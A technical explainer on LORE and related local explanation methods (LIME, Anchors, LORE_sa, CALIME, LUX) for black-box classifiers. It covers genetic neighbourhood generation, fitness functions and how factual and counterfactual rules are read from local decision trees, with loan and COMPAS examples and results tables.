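# Local rule explanations from decision trees fitted on synthetic neighbours: LORE and related methods

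## What do these methods explain, and what does an explanation look like?

LORE (LOcal Rule-based Explanations), published in 2018 by computer scientists in Pisa, explains why a machine-learning classifier put a particular input in a particular class. It fits a small decision tree to the classifier's behaviour on similar inputs and turns branches of that tree into if-then rules. One rule gives the reason for the decision, and further rules give changes that would have led to a different one. Related methods from the same years, including LIME and Anchors, also explain one prediction at a time without access to the classifier's internals.

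### A refused loan

*Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Black-Box Decision Making* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, 2019) presents LORE with the example of a loan applicant, a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 and no car. The bank's classifier returns "deny", and the applicant wants to know why and what would have changed the answer.

A classifier is a function b that takes an instance x, a list of values for features such as age, job and income, and returns a class, such as b(x) = deny. The function is a black box if its inner workings are unknown, or if they are known but people cannot read them. A neural network is the usual example of the second case, since its output can depend on millions of numbers. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) also count mixtures of learned models, legacy software and hand-coded expert systems as black boxes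 in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, the preprint that introduced LORE. LORE works the same way on all of these, provided someone can feed inputs to the function and record its outputs.

The method therefore explains only how the classifier's output depends on its input near x. It does not recover the classifier's internal computation or show whether the refusal was a good decision. That may still be enough for the person affected. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) list three ways that person could use an explanation: to understand the decision, to find grounds for contesting it, and to learn what to change to get the desired result in future. They argue that none of these requires an account of the algorithm's internal logic.

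### A readable stand-in

A decision tree is a classifier that people can read. It sends an instance through a series of tests on single features, from a starting node (the root) to an end node (a leaf) that carries a class. For the loan case the 2019 article has this tree:

```
age ≤ 25?
├─ yes: job?
│   ├─ clerk: income ≤ 900?
│   │   ├─ yes: deny
│   │   └─ no: grant
│   └─ employer: age ≤ 17?
│       ├─ yes: deny
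│       └─ no: grant
└─ no: income ≤ 1500?
    ├─ yes: car?
    │   ├─ no: deny
    │   └─ yes: grant
    └─ no: grant
```

Each test in the tree is a split condition. An instance's root-to-leaf path consists of the tests it meets and their outcomes. The clerk's path runs through age ≤ 25, job = clerk and income ≤ 900, and ends at "deny".

This tree is a surrogate for the bank's classifier, meaning a readable model trained to reproduce the outputs of an unreadable one. It is a local surrogate because it only has to agree with the classifier on inputs close to the clerk's. An applicant with very different data would get a different tree. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) calls this requirement local fidelity and points out that it does not imply fidelity everywhere, because a feature that matters for the model as a whole may not matter for this applicant, and vice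 versa.

LIME randomly perturbs the instance, labels each perturbation with the black box, and gives more weight to those closer to the original. It then fits a linear model with only a few non-zero coefficients, which are the explanation. For example, when a classifier diagnoses a patient with flu, the explanation shows sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

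Two years later, the same researchers replaced the coefficients with a rule. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) start from an empty rule and add one condition at a time until they can be confident that at least 95% of the perturbed inputs satisfying it receive the same class as the original. One such rule, for a model that predicts which loans will go bad, is "FICO score ≤ 649", where FICO is an American credit score.

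LORE fits a surrogate, as LIME does, and delivers a rule, as Anchors does. Its main addition is an explicit account of what would have changed the outcome. The 2018 preprint observes that a LIME coefficient gives only a rough indication of where to look for a different decision, and an anchor has no obvious extension that would provide this information. The preprint also claims as an advantage that LORE is "parameter-free", whereas LIME's users must choose how many features an explanation contains and Anchors' users must choose a precision level. This is true of the form of the explanation, but the algorithm still needs preset values for the number of artificial inputs and for the procedure that generates them.

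### The two parts of an explanation

A LORE explanation is a pair:

e = ⟨p → y, Φ⟩

The first part, p → y, is the factual rule. Its premise p is the set of split conditions on the instance's path through the tree, and y is the class at the end of that path. The second part, Φ, is a set of counterfactual rules, each of which leads to a class other than y. For the clerk, the whole explanation is as follows.

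**Factual rule**

- {age ≤ 25, job = clerk, income ≤ 900} → deny

**Counterfactual rules (Φ)**

- {age ≤ 25, job = clerk, income > 900} → grant
- {17 < age ≤ 25, job = employer} → grant

The classifier refused a loan to a clerk aged 25 or under with an income of 900 or less. The same applicant would have got the loan with a higher income or as an employer.

Every split condition confines a feature to an interval, which may have infinite bounds, so income ≤ 900 means the interval from −∞ to 900. Guidotti and colleagues write a counterfactual rule as p[δ] → y′, where y′ differs from y, δ is a set of new conditions, and p[δ] is the premise p updated with δ, whose conditions replace any in p on the same features. If δ is {income > 900}, the clerk's premise {age ≤ 25, job = clerk, income ≤ 900} becomes {age ≤ 25, job = clerk, income > 900}. LORE keeps only the counterfactual rules that require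 the fewest changes.

The factual rule does not contain this information, because its conditions are sufficient for the decision but may not be necessary. An applicant can break one of them and still get the same decision. When the clerk turns 26, for example, the condition age ≤ 25 no longer holds and the factual rule no longer applies, but an income of 800 without a car also leads to "deny" on the other side of the tree.

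The short form in which the 2019 article prints its counterfactuals also needs careful reading. The income rule, {income > 900} → grant, is correct for the clerk because the clerk's other features stay the same. It would be wrong as a general rule about loans, because a 30-year-old with an income of 1,000 and no car also ends at "deny".

Both parts of the explanation are paths in the local tree, so they are true of the tree by construction, but they may not be true of the bank's classifier. The preprint defines the local tree as c = ζ(b, x), where ζ is the procedure that derives it from the black box b and the instance x. It defines the explanation as e = ε(c, x), where ε is the procedure that reads rules from the tree. The black box does not appear in the second formula, so if the tree imitates it badly, the rules inherit the error, and a reader can't tell this from their wording.

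An explanation of this form can also be useful to someone other than the person it concerns. Guidotti and colleagues give an example from COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The factual rule is {age ≤ 39, race = African-American, recidivist = True} → High Risk, and one of the counterfactual rules changes only the race, to white. The defendant can't act on this counterfactual, but a judge could take it as a sign that the system is biased against black defendants.

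### A region or a single example

Wachter and colleagues had instead used one concrete case to show what would have changed the decision. In their example, a lender turns down an applicant with an annual income of £30,000 and would have approved the loan at £45,000. A counterfactual explanation, as they define it, states that the model returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned p′ if those variables had taken other values and all the others had stayed the same. Ideally, the new values are as close as possible to the old ones. Wachter and colleagues call this the "closest possible world", a term from analytic philosophy. Finding such a case is an optimisation problem, a search over possible inputs for one that is close to x and gets a different result.

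The conditions of a counterfactual rule set ranges that together define a box in the space of possible applicants, and the local tree returns "grant" everywhere inside it. A reader cannot tell from the figure of £45,000 alone whether £44,000 would also have been enough, but the clerk's first counterfactual rule gives the threshold. Raising the clerk's income to just above 900 and leaving everything else unchanged also produces a counterfactual instance of the kind Wachter and colleagues had in mind.

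Guidotti and colleagues regard the rule as the richer answer for this reason, and it probably is, but a single example is easier to check because it takes only one query to the bank's black-box classifier. A rule covers every applicant who meets its conditions, including many on whom the classifier has never been queried, and a tree fitted to a finite sample cannot guarantee that the classifier would treat them all alike.

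Wachter and colleagues were wary of relying on the single closest counterfactual, because the smallest change may involve something the person cannot alter. They suggest that several diverse counterfactuals will often help more. LORE can offer several, since Φ is a set, but the original method chooses them by the number of changes, regardless of whether the applicant could make them.

### Where the method came from

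The idea of explaining a black box with a decision tree is much older than LORE. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree using a trained neural network as an oracle it can query without limit. An ordinary tree-learning program runs short of data towards the bottom of the tree, because every split divides the remaining examples. TREPAN avoids this by generating new inputs that satisfy all the conditions so far and having the network classify them. On four data sets, with at most 15 internal nodes per tree, the extracted trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of the test examples. Craven and Shavlik also noted that the procedure would work on other opaque systems, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers.

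Like TREPAN, LORE queries the model and fits a decision tree to the outputs, but TREPAN produces one tree for the entire network, while LORE doesn't try to cover the whole model. TREPAN's splits can also take the form "at least m of these n conditions", which is harder to turn into a plain rule than the single-feature tests in the loan tree.

The 2018 LORE preprint appeared around the time the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation came into force. It interpreted the regulation as requiring that people receive explanations, and presented LORE as a way to provide them. That interpretation was disputed. Wachter and colleagues held that the regulation contained no legally binding right to explanation, but argued for offering counterfactuals anyway. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, a position paper by Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues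 (2018), proposed a larger programme called "local-first". It would explain every training example separately, then merge similar explanations step by step into an account of the whole model. LORE carries out the local part of that programme.

The 2019 article described the method more briefly and emphasised the terms "factual" and "counterfactual". Both early versions handle only tabular data and decisions between two classes. In 2022 the Pisa group introduced LORE_sa ("stable and actionable"), which merges several local trees into one to make the result less dependent on chance, and accepts constraints such as "age cannot change". It also extends the method to more than two classes, to images and to text.

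### What LORE takes for granted

Guidotti and colleagues assume that explaining one decision at a time is enough, that users can understand elementary logic rules, and that the black box can be queried as many times as necessary.

The case for explaining decisions one at a time rests on the conjecture that the boundary between "grant" and "deny" has a good chance of being simple close to any one applicant, even though it may be arbitrarily complicated over all possible applicants. Pedreschi and colleagues support this with an argument from overfitting, which is when a model memorises its training data and does badly on anything new. If the boundary were complicated around every training example, the model would probably be overfitted, and they assume it is not. The boundary is therefore unlikely to be complicated everywhere, but it could still be complicated around the applicant whose decision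 is being explained.

Ribeiro and colleagues, who share the general approach, warn in the *Anchors* paper that even local behaviour can be extremely non-linear. In one of their film-review examples, the word "not" counts towards a positive verdict because it appears in "not bad", whereas in "not good" it would count against one. A decision tree can represent this dependence between two words and a linear model cannot, which is some reason to prefer a tree as the local surrogate.

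The Pisa group argue that logic rules are close to the language of reasoning and easy to turn into a narrative for readers with other backgrounds. Their preprint did not test this on people and left such experiments to future work. In the *Anchors* paper's user study, participants who saw anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs more precisely and with less effort than those who saw linear explanations. This is encouraging for rules in general, but the study did not test LORE's combination of a factual rule and counterfactual rules.

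Unlimited querying is realistic in the situations the authors mention, a court case or a company stress-testing its own product, but an individual applicant will rarely have that access. With the preprint's settings of 1,000 artificial inputs and ten rounds of generation, a single explanation takes thousands of queries, so in practice it would have to come from the bank or from someone with the power to make the bank cooperate. LORE needs the range of values each feature can take, and preferably how common the different values are, but it does not need the bank's training data.

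LORE first uses a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates feature values over several rounds, to generate a synthetic neighbourhood Z of inputs similar to x, about half in the same class as x and half in the other. The black box then labels each input in Z, and a standard tree-learning program fits the local tree c to the labelled inputs. Finally, LORE takes the factual rule from the path that x follows in c, and the counterfactual rules from the paths that lead to a different class and have the fewest conditions that x violates.

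## How are the synthetic neighbours generated?

In 2018, Guidotti and colleagues objected to drawing artificial inputs at random, the simplest method, because random draws ignore how the black box's decisions are distributed around x. If the bank refuses nearly everyone who resembles the clerk, a random sample consists almost entirely of refusals, and a tree fitted to it can be right most of the time by always predicting "deny".

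LORE instead uses a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on biological evolution. The algorithm keeps a population of candidates, scores each one with a fitness function, and forms the next generation by recombining and altering those that score best. In LORE, each candidate is an applicant with a value for every feature.

### From one applicant to a thousand

The 2018 version works as follows:

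1. Fill the population with 500 copies of x.
2. Select the candidates with the highest fitness.
3. Apply two-point crossover with probability 0.5. This picks two parents and two features at random and swaps the parents' values for those features.
4. Apply mutation with probability 0.2. This replaces feature values with new ones, drawn at random from each feature's own distribution.
5. Score the new candidates and return to step 2, for ten generations in all.

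The algorithm runs twice, once to find neighbours with the same label as x and once to find neighbours with a different label. LORE joins the two sets of 500 to form Z.

Suppose mutation has produced two clerks, a 22-year-old with an income of 1,100 and no car, and a 24-year-old with an income of 800 and a car. If crossover swaps income and car, the children are a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 and a car, and a 24-year-old clerk with an income of 1,100 and no car. Crossover has no effect at the start, when all the parents are identical, so the first differences have to come from mutation.

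The distribution in step 4 describes how often each value occurs among real cases. In their experiments, Guidotti and colleagues took it from the test set, the people whose decisions they were going to explain. The new value does not depend on the old one, so a mutated income can jump from 800 to 3,000 in a single step. The fitness function then has to filter out candidates that have moved too far from x.

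### Distance and fitness

LORE measures how far a candidate z is from x with a distance d between 0 and 1, which treats categories and numbers separately. With m features, of which h are categorical, the formula is:

d(x, z) = (h/m) · SM(x, z) + ((m − h)/m) · NE(x, z)

SM (simple matching) is the share of categorical features on which x and z differ, and NE is a normalised Euclidean distance over the continuous features. The loan case has four features, two of them categorical (job and car). A neighbour with the clerk's job, no car and a normalised distance of 0.2 in age and income has d = 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.1. If the neighbour does have a car, SM rises to 0.5 and d to 0.35. Changing any one category adds 1/m to the distance, so moving from clerk to employer counts as much as buying a car.

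The two fitness functions of 2018, which the algorithm maximises, are:

- same-label fitness(z) = I[b(x) = b(z)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − I[x = z]
- different-label fitness(z) = I[b(x) ≠ b(z)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − I[x = z]

I[…] is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards the wanted label, and the second rewards closeness to x. The third cancels the closeness reward for an exact copy of x.

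| Candidate | Score in the same-label run | Score in the different-label run |
|---|---|---|
| Same label as x, d = 0.1 | 1 + 0.9 − 0 = 1.9 | 0 + 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 |
| Different label, d = 0.1 | 0 + 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 | 1 + 0.9 − 0 = 1.9 |
| x itself | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.0 | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0.0 |

Since d never exceeds 1, a neighbour with the wanted label scores at least 1, and one with the unwanted label scores less than 1. Distance therefore only affects the order among candidates with the same label.

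In the different-label run, every candidate scores 0 for its label and 1 − d for closeness until one gets a different decision. Until then, the formula ranks the candidates nearest to x highest, even if others have moved towards the boundary between "deny" and "grant". The first candidate to cross the boundary therefore has to come from a chance mutation or crossover. This weakness matters little where one large jump in income is enough to change the decision, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee that any candidate will cross within ten generations.

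### Probabilities in place of labels

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2022), in *Stable and actionable explanations of black-box models through factual and counterfactual rules*, the paper that introduced LORE_sa, replaced the label check with a comparison of probabilities. Many classifiers return a probability for each class, and b_p(z) is the list of these for candidate z. The difference between two lists is their cosine distance l, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them as vectors. It is 0 for identical lists and 1 for two lists that each put all the probability on a different class. The new functions, which the algorithm minimises, are:

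- same-label fitness(z) = I∞[x = z] + d(x, z) + l(b_p(x), b_p(z))
- different-label fitness(z) = I∞[x = z] + d(x, z) + 1 − l(b_p(x), b_p(z))

The first term is infinite for a copy of x and 0 for anything else. In the different-label run, a candidate that lowers the probability of "deny" from 0.9 to 0.7 now scores better than an equally distant one that leaves it at 0.9, so the search can detect progress before the decision changes.

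The two runs contribute the same number of candidates, but the new functions no longer check whether each candidate has the intended label. Joining the results therefore can't guarantee that the labels are balanced, although Guidotti and colleagues write that it "guarantees" a balanced neighbourhood.

Take an applicant whom the classifier refuses by a narrow margin, with probabilities of 0.55 for "deny" and 0.45 for "grant", and a neighbour with the reverse, (0.45, 0.55), whom it accepts. The label distance between them is:

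l = 1 − (0.55 · 0.45 + 0.45 · 0.55) / (0.55² + 0.45²) = 1 − 0.495/0.505 ≈ 0.02

The decision has flipped, but the label distance is close to zero. If this neighbour is at d = 0.10, its score in the different-label run is 0.10 + 0.98 = 1.08. Another neighbour at d = 0.05, which the classifier still refuses with (0.55, 0.45), scores 0.05 + 1 = 1.05. Lower scores are better, so the refused neighbour ranks ahead of the accepted one, even though this run is meant to collect acceptances. Under the 2018 function, where higher scores were better, the accepted neighbour would have scored 1.9 and the refused one 0.95.

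The harm depends on the black box. If a third neighbour at d = 0.20 has probabilities of (0.20, 0.80), it scores about 1.00, higher than both of the others. The different-label run will therefore find real acceptances where the probabilities change quickly, and the risk is greatest for borderline applicants where they change slowly. Misplaced candidates affect only the proportions of the labels, because LORE_sa labels all of Z with the black box before it fits the trees. A refusal in the different-label half still enters the training data as a refusal. For classifiers that return a label without probabilities, LORE_sa sets l to 0 or 1, and the label takes priority again.

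The new function also changes which acceptances the search selects, and these can lie well beyond the decision boundary. Suppose the classifier gives x probabilities of (0.95, 0.05) for refusal and acceptance. A neighbour at d = 0.1 that it only just accepts, with (0.45, 0.55), scores 0.77. The search prefers a neighbour at d = 0.3 that it accepts almost with certainty, with (0.05, 0.95), because that neighbour has a lower score of 0.40.

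LORE_sa raises the number of generations to 20, the crossover probability to 0.7 and the mutation probability to 0.5, and it generates five neighbourhoods for each explanation. It therefore scores 5 · 2 · 500 · 20 = 100,000 candidates, compared with 2 · 500 · 10 = 10,000 in the 2018 version. Generating the neighbourhoods takes more than 90% of the run time. With a support vector machine as the black box, one explanation took about 8 seconds on the COMPAS data and 62 seconds on Adult, a census data set, while LIME took 1.5 and 3.1 seconds. The ten runs of the genetic algorithm are independent, so a faster implementation could run them in parallel.

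### What the genetic search adds

In 2018 Guidotti and colleagues compared the genetic algorithm with four simpler sources of neighbours on three data sets: Adult (48,842 people, classified by whether they earn more than 50,000 dollars), COMPAS (over 10,000 defendants) and German (1,000 borrowers). The black boxes were support vector machines, random forests of 100 trees and neural networks. The figures below are averages over all of them. Hit is the share of explained instances on which the local tree agrees with the black box, and fidelity is their agreement on the neighbourhood Z, measured by the F1 score.

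| Source of Z | Hit | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm (LORE) | 0.962 | 0.993 |
| The 100 nearest real cases | 0.924 | 0.855 |
| Nearest cases plus random inputs | 0.946 | 0.904 |
| Nearest cases plus random inputs, reduced by instance selection | 0.916 | 0.869 |
| Nearest cases plus random inputs, balanced by oversampling | 0.968 | 0.965 |

Instance selection reduces a data set to a smaller subset, and random oversampling duplicates examples from the rarer class until both classes are equally common.

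The preprint concludes that LORE outperformed every alternative, but oversampling has a hit rate 0.006 higher, a difference too small to matter in itself. Oversampling only repeats existing inputs, yet it raises fidelity from 0.904 to 0.965, which closes about two thirds of the gap between the random sample and LORE. Much of the benefit in these two columns therefore seems to come from having both classes in equal numbers, which does not require a genetic algorithm. LORE's lead is clearer when the test concerns counterfactual instances.

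The scores in the fidelity column are also inflated for all five methods, because Guidotti and colleagues tested each tree on the same inputs they had fitted it to. A neighbourhood that is easy to separate gives a high score even if it is a poor sample of the black box's behaviour near x.

The 2022 paper isolates the generator's effect better, because Guidotti and colleagues ran LORE_sa once with its usual genetic neighbourhoods and once with purely random ones, and left the rest of the method unchanged. Each cell below gives the figure for genetic neighbourhoods first and the figure for random ones second. Coverage here is the share of Z that satisfies the premise of the factual rule.

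| Data set or black box | Fidelity | Coverage | Conditions in the factual rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.99 / 0.87 | 0.57 / 0.56 | 3.7 / 4.7 |
| COMPAS | 0.99 / 0.93 | 0.44 / 0.39 | 5.0 / 3.8 |
| German | 1.00 / 0.89 | 0.87 / 0.88 | 1.0 / 1.3 |
| Deep neural network | 0.99 / 0.85 | 0.55 / 0.83 | 7.0 / 3.5 |
| Neural network | 0.99 / 0.88 | 0.32 / 0.83 | 6.9 / 3.1 |
| Random forest | 0.97 / 0.76 | 0.36 / 0.67 | 3.4 / 3.3 |

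The genetic neighbourhoods give higher fidelity in every row, and the gain is largest for random forests. In the rows for black boxes, the rules also become narrower, and for both kinds of neural network they are about twice as long. Guidotti and colleagues attribute the random version's short, broad rules to a poorer approximation of the decision boundary. This is plausible, but it means that the extra fidelity comes with rules that are harder to read and apply to fewer cases.

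They also report a silhouette score, which compares the average distance from x to its different-label neighbours with the average distance to its same-label neighbours. The genetic version scores higher throughout, for example 0.54 against 0.14 on COMPAS, and they take this to confirm that its neighbourhoods are compact and separate the boundary well. But the score rises when the different-label neighbours move away from x, so a high value doesn't show that the sample is concentrated at the boundary.

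The choice of distance function had little effect on fidelity in tests. On the German data in 2018, fidelity was 0.976 with cosine distance and 0.967 with normalised Euclidean distance, and the hit rates were 0.938 and 0.966. The preprint attributes this to the tree, which turns individual inputs into broad ranges and so smooths over small differences in the sample. In 2022, fidelity stayed at 0.98 or above with all three distances tested, but the explanations for similar people differed more with some distances than with others. On a set of credit data from FICO, the measure of this difference was 0.07 with Euclidean distance and 0.27 with cosine distance.

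The genetic algorithm's settings have a limited effect on the results. On the German data, fitness levelled off after about ten generations, and fidelity was then close to its maximum. A larger neighbourhood improved the hit rate but hardly changed fidelity, and the choice of 1,000 inputs was a compromise with run time. On COMPAS in 2022, most measures were stable after ten generations, and populations of more than 1,000 mainly produced longer rules. The crossover probability affected only rule length, which suggests that the search depends mainly on mutation and selection, at least on that data set.

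### Applicants who could not exist

The main objection to LORE's generator is that it ignores how features depend on one another, because mutation draws each value separately. The 2022 paper states in a footnote that the method treats features as independent and does not estimate their joint distribution. A mutated applicant can therefore have a common age and a common education level that almost nobody of that age has.

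*Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Cinquini and Guidotti, 2022) gives an example from LIME, which has the same problem. A bank refuses a loan to a 24-year-old with a high-school education, an income of 800 and a 20-hour working week. One of the random neighbours is a 24-year-old with a doctorate, an income of 900 and the same working hours. LIME could then name low education as the main reason for the refusal by comparing the applicant with people like this, who hardly exist. LORE's distance function helps somewhat because it favours candidates that keep most of x's values, but changing a single feature can still create an impossible person.

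The black box was probably never trained on such people, so its predictions about them are extrapolations, and the local tree has to reproduce these along with the rest. Bobek and Nalepa (2023), in *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*, use the term "phantom branches" for parts of the tree that rest entirely on generated inputs. They plotted the neighbours that LORE generated for an example data set, together with those of EXPLAN, another local explainer based on decision trees. Both methods altered the distribution of the data and produced phantom branches, which made the trees larger and led to counterfactuals in regions without any real cases. The plots show that this can happen, but not how often it happens on data such as Adult or COMPAS.

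Bobek and Nalepa also criticise choosing neighbours by distance. If the data fall into several clusters and x lies near the border between two of them, an explanation may need only that border. In their example, LORE and EXPLAN also included more distant clusters.

Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021) make a broader criticism in *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a review of methods that produce counterfactuals for any black box. They argue that these methods lack a basis in causal theory and so present correlations as if they were causes and effects. This criticism is serious for a person seeking advice, because education, age and income affect each other, and changing one will often change the others.

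How serious the objection is depends on what the explanation is for. The black box does return the recorded answer for the 24-year-old with a doctorate. An auditor might want this comparison because it separates the effect of education from the effect of age, which real data rarely allow. The refused applicant needs to know what happens to people who could exist. LORE does not distinguish between these uses. In the conclusion of the 2022 paper, Guidotti and colleagues accept that their synthetic inputs may not respect correlations such as the one between age and education, and propose building knowledge of such dependencies into the generator.

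### Other ways to choose the neighbours

In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) argue that a surrogate meant to imitate a decision boundary should learn from inputs around that boundary, and that x may not be the best centre for the sample. Their procedure generates inputs in a growing sphere around x until one gets a different label from x. It then draws the surrogate's training inputs uniformly from a second sphere centred on that point.

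They tested this with linear surrogates like LIME's. They measured local fidelity by checking how well the surrogate reproduced the black box's outputs on new inputs drawn from a ball around x. The ball's radius was 5% of the distance from x to the farthest instance in the data. The middle column is for a version of LIME that gives more weight to nearby inputs.

| Data set | LIME | LIME, narrower weighting | Sample centred on the boundary |
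|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons (artificial) | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The gains are large on every data set except the artificial one, where narrower weighting was nearly as good. This test is also fairer than the fidelity columns for LORE, because the scoring inputs do not come from the surrogate's training sample.

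Guidotti and colleagues claim in the 2022 paper that LORE_sa's two fitness functions have the same effect as moving the centre to the boundary. The claim fits the 2018 functions better, because their different-label run keeps the nearest inputs that get another decision, and those lie close to the boundary. The 2022 function can score more distant inputs higher if their probabilities are more decisive, as with the confidently refused applicant. The 2022 ablation did not include Laugel and colleagues' sampler, so it can't show whether the two approaches have the same effect. Their sampler can also generate impossible people, since a uniform draw from a sphere ignores correlations just as mutation does.

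Poyiadzi, Renard and Laugel (2021), in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, trace such disagreements to differing definitions of a neighbourhood, which are usually left implicit in surrogate methods. A sample around x shows how the classifier treats people like the clerk, while a sample around the nearest boundary shows what separates the clerk from an acceptance. LORE's factual rule is closer to the first kind of explanation and its counterfactual rules to the second, but both come from the same tree and the same sample.

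Guidotti and Monreale (2020), in *Data-Agnostic Local Neighborhood Generation*, looked for a generator that would work on any type of data. Their method transforms an instance into a common form, then perturbs it there with a set of generative operators. They report that the resulting neighbourhoods are realistic, compact and dense. Later versions of LORE for images use a related idea and generate neighbours in a latent space.

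Cinquini and Guidotti address correlations directly with CALIME, a version of LIME that generates neighbours from a causal graph. The graph shows which features influence which others, and an algorithm infers it from a reference data set. CALIME then learns a distribution for each feature that has no causes in the graph and a regression model for each of the others. To create a neighbour, it draws new values for some of the features without causes and recalculates everything that depends on them. If the graph contains an arrow from age to education, education can change only when age does, and the regression model predicts the new level from the new age.

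In tests with random forests and neural networks on five data sets, Cinquini and Guidotti found that CALIME imitated the black box more faithfully than LIME and gave more stable explanations. They write that the same generator could easily be adapted to LORE, but CALIME handles only continuous features, whereas most of LORE's test data mix numbers and categories. The algorithm that infers the graph also assumes that no hidden factor influences several features at once and that there are no feedback loops, and neither assumption is safe for data about people. Finally, if education never varies among synthetic neighbours of the same age, the surrogate can't reliably separate the effects of education and age on the bank's classifier.

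Bobek and Nalepa's method, LUX, relies mainly on real cases, selecting the dense clusters that most influence the decision boundary, and adds few artificial inputs. It uses SHAP, which measures how much each feature contributes to a prediction, to generate these inputs in the direction of the boundary. LUX then fits a modified decision tree whose splits can combine two features, so a single split can follow a slanted boundary that LORE's tree would have to approximate in steps, using separate conditions.

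Bobek and Nalepa report that LUX produced simpler rules than LORE, EXPLAN and Anchors, with higher fidelity and better agreement with real data. Because the methods differ in both the tree and the sampling, it is hard to tell how much of this improvement comes from the neighbours alone. LUX and CALIME also need a representative set of real cases, which the bank would have but the refused clerk would not. LORE needs only the range and frequency of each feature's values, but with so little information it has to assume that the features are independent.

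## How are the factual and counterfactual rules read from the tree?

Once LORE has fitted the local tree, it can write the explanation without querying the black box again.

### From one applicant to three rules

For applicants aged 25 or under, the tree in LORE_sa's loan example tests sex where the clerk's tree tests job:

```
age ≤ 25?
├─ yes: sex?
│   ├─ male: income ≤ 900?
│   │   ├─ yes: deny
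│   │   └─ no: grant
│   └─ female: age ≤ 17?
│       ├─ yes: deny
│       └─ no: grant
└─ no: income ≤ 1500?
    ├─ yes: car?
    │   ├─ no: deny
    │   └─ yes: grant
    └─ no: grant
```

The applicant is a 22-year-old man with an income of 800 and no car. He is under 25, takes the branch for men and earns less than 900, so the tree returns "deny". The tests on his path form the factual rule:

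{age ≤ 25, sex = male, income ≤ 900} → deny

The rule does not mention the car because the tree never tests it on this path.

Four other paths lead to "grant":

| Path | Conditions | Conditions he violates | nf |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ | age ≤ 25, sex = male, income > 900 | income | 1 |
| q₂ | 17 < age ≤ 25, sex = female | sex | 1 |
| q₃ | age > 25, income ≤ 1500, car = yes | age, car | 2 |
| q₄ | age > 25, income > 1500 | age, income | 2 |

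The last column gives nf(q, x), the number of split conditions on path q that x violates:

nf(q, x) = |{sc ∈ q : x does not satisfy sc}|

LORE keeps the paths with the lowest count, which here are q₁ and q₂. The applicant would have got the loan with an income above 900, or as a woman. LORE_sa can exclude the second rule if someone specifies that sex must stay fixed.

The count of violated conditions is meant to equal the number of features that have to change. This requires first merging conditions on the same feature into one interval, like 17 < age ≤ 25 in q₂. Without merging, if a path tested income > 900 and later income > 1,200, an applicant with an income of 800 would violate two conditions, even though only one feature would have to change.

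Guidotti and colleagues give a short procedure for the search, where y is the class that the local tree c assigns to x:

```
Q ← all paths in c that end in a class other than y
Φ ← empty set
min ← infinity
for each path q in Q, ending in class y′:
    n ← nf(q, x)
    if n < min:
        Φ ← {q → y′}
        min ← n
    else if n = min:
        add q → y′ to Φ
return Φ
```

On the loan tree, q₁ sets the minimum to 1, q₂ ties with it, and q₃ and q₄ drop out. The order makes no difference, because a path with fewer violations replaces everything collected so far. (The 2018 preprint works through a similar tree and prints "deny" as the outcome of both counterfactual rules, which must be a misprint for "grant".)

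The procedure returns whole paths, so it does not need to compute δ, the set of changed conditions. To recover δ, one can walk up the tree from the applicant's leaf to the node where the two paths split, removing each condition passed, and then down to the other leaf, adding each new one. Between the applicant's leaf and q₂, this removes income ≤ 900 and sex = male, and adds sex = female and age > 17.

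LORE also turns each rule into a counterfactual instance. For every condition that x violates, it changes the feature to the nearest value that satisfies the condition and leaves the other features unchanged. For q₁ the result is a 22-year-old man with no car and an income of 900 + ε, where ε is a small positive amount, since an income of exactly 900 still leads to "deny". For q₂ the result is a 22-year-old woman with an income of 800 and no car. LORE_sa then checks each instance with the black box and discards it if the decision does not change.

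### Rules that are true of the tree

A rule is consistent with the local tree if the tree returns the rule's class for every input that satisfies its premise. A rule made from a complete path is always consistent with the tree, but the black box may not return the same class for those inputs.

The tree's threshold of 900 can differ from the bank's own. LORE_sa builds its trees with CART, a standard algorithm whose common implementations place a threshold halfway between two neighbouring values in the sample. Suppose that, among the synthetic young men, the highest income the bank refuses is 860 and the lowest it accepts is 940. The tree then splits at 900, although the bank's threshold could be anywhere between the two. If it is 930, the bank will refuse the counterfactual instance with an income just above 900. Choosing the nearest value that satisfies the rule therefore makes the counterfactual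 instance most sensitive to small errors in the threshold.

A leaf is normally labelled with the majority class of the neighbours that reach it, so a rule can give the wrong class for some of the inputs in Z. The 2018 version also takes the class in the factual rule from the tree rather than the black box. If the two disagree about the applicant, the rule explains a decision the bank never made. LORE_sa checks for this disagreement and starts again if it finds one.

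### What counts as the smallest change?

Counting violated conditions ignores how far each feature has to move. For example, the tree also refuses a 26-year-old man with an income of 890 and no car. Path q₄ requires his income to rise by more than two thirds, to above 1,500, and counts as one change. Path q₁ requires him to be one year younger and earn slightly over 10 more, and counts as two. LORE therefore drops q₁ and keeps q₄, along with q₃, for which he only needs a car.

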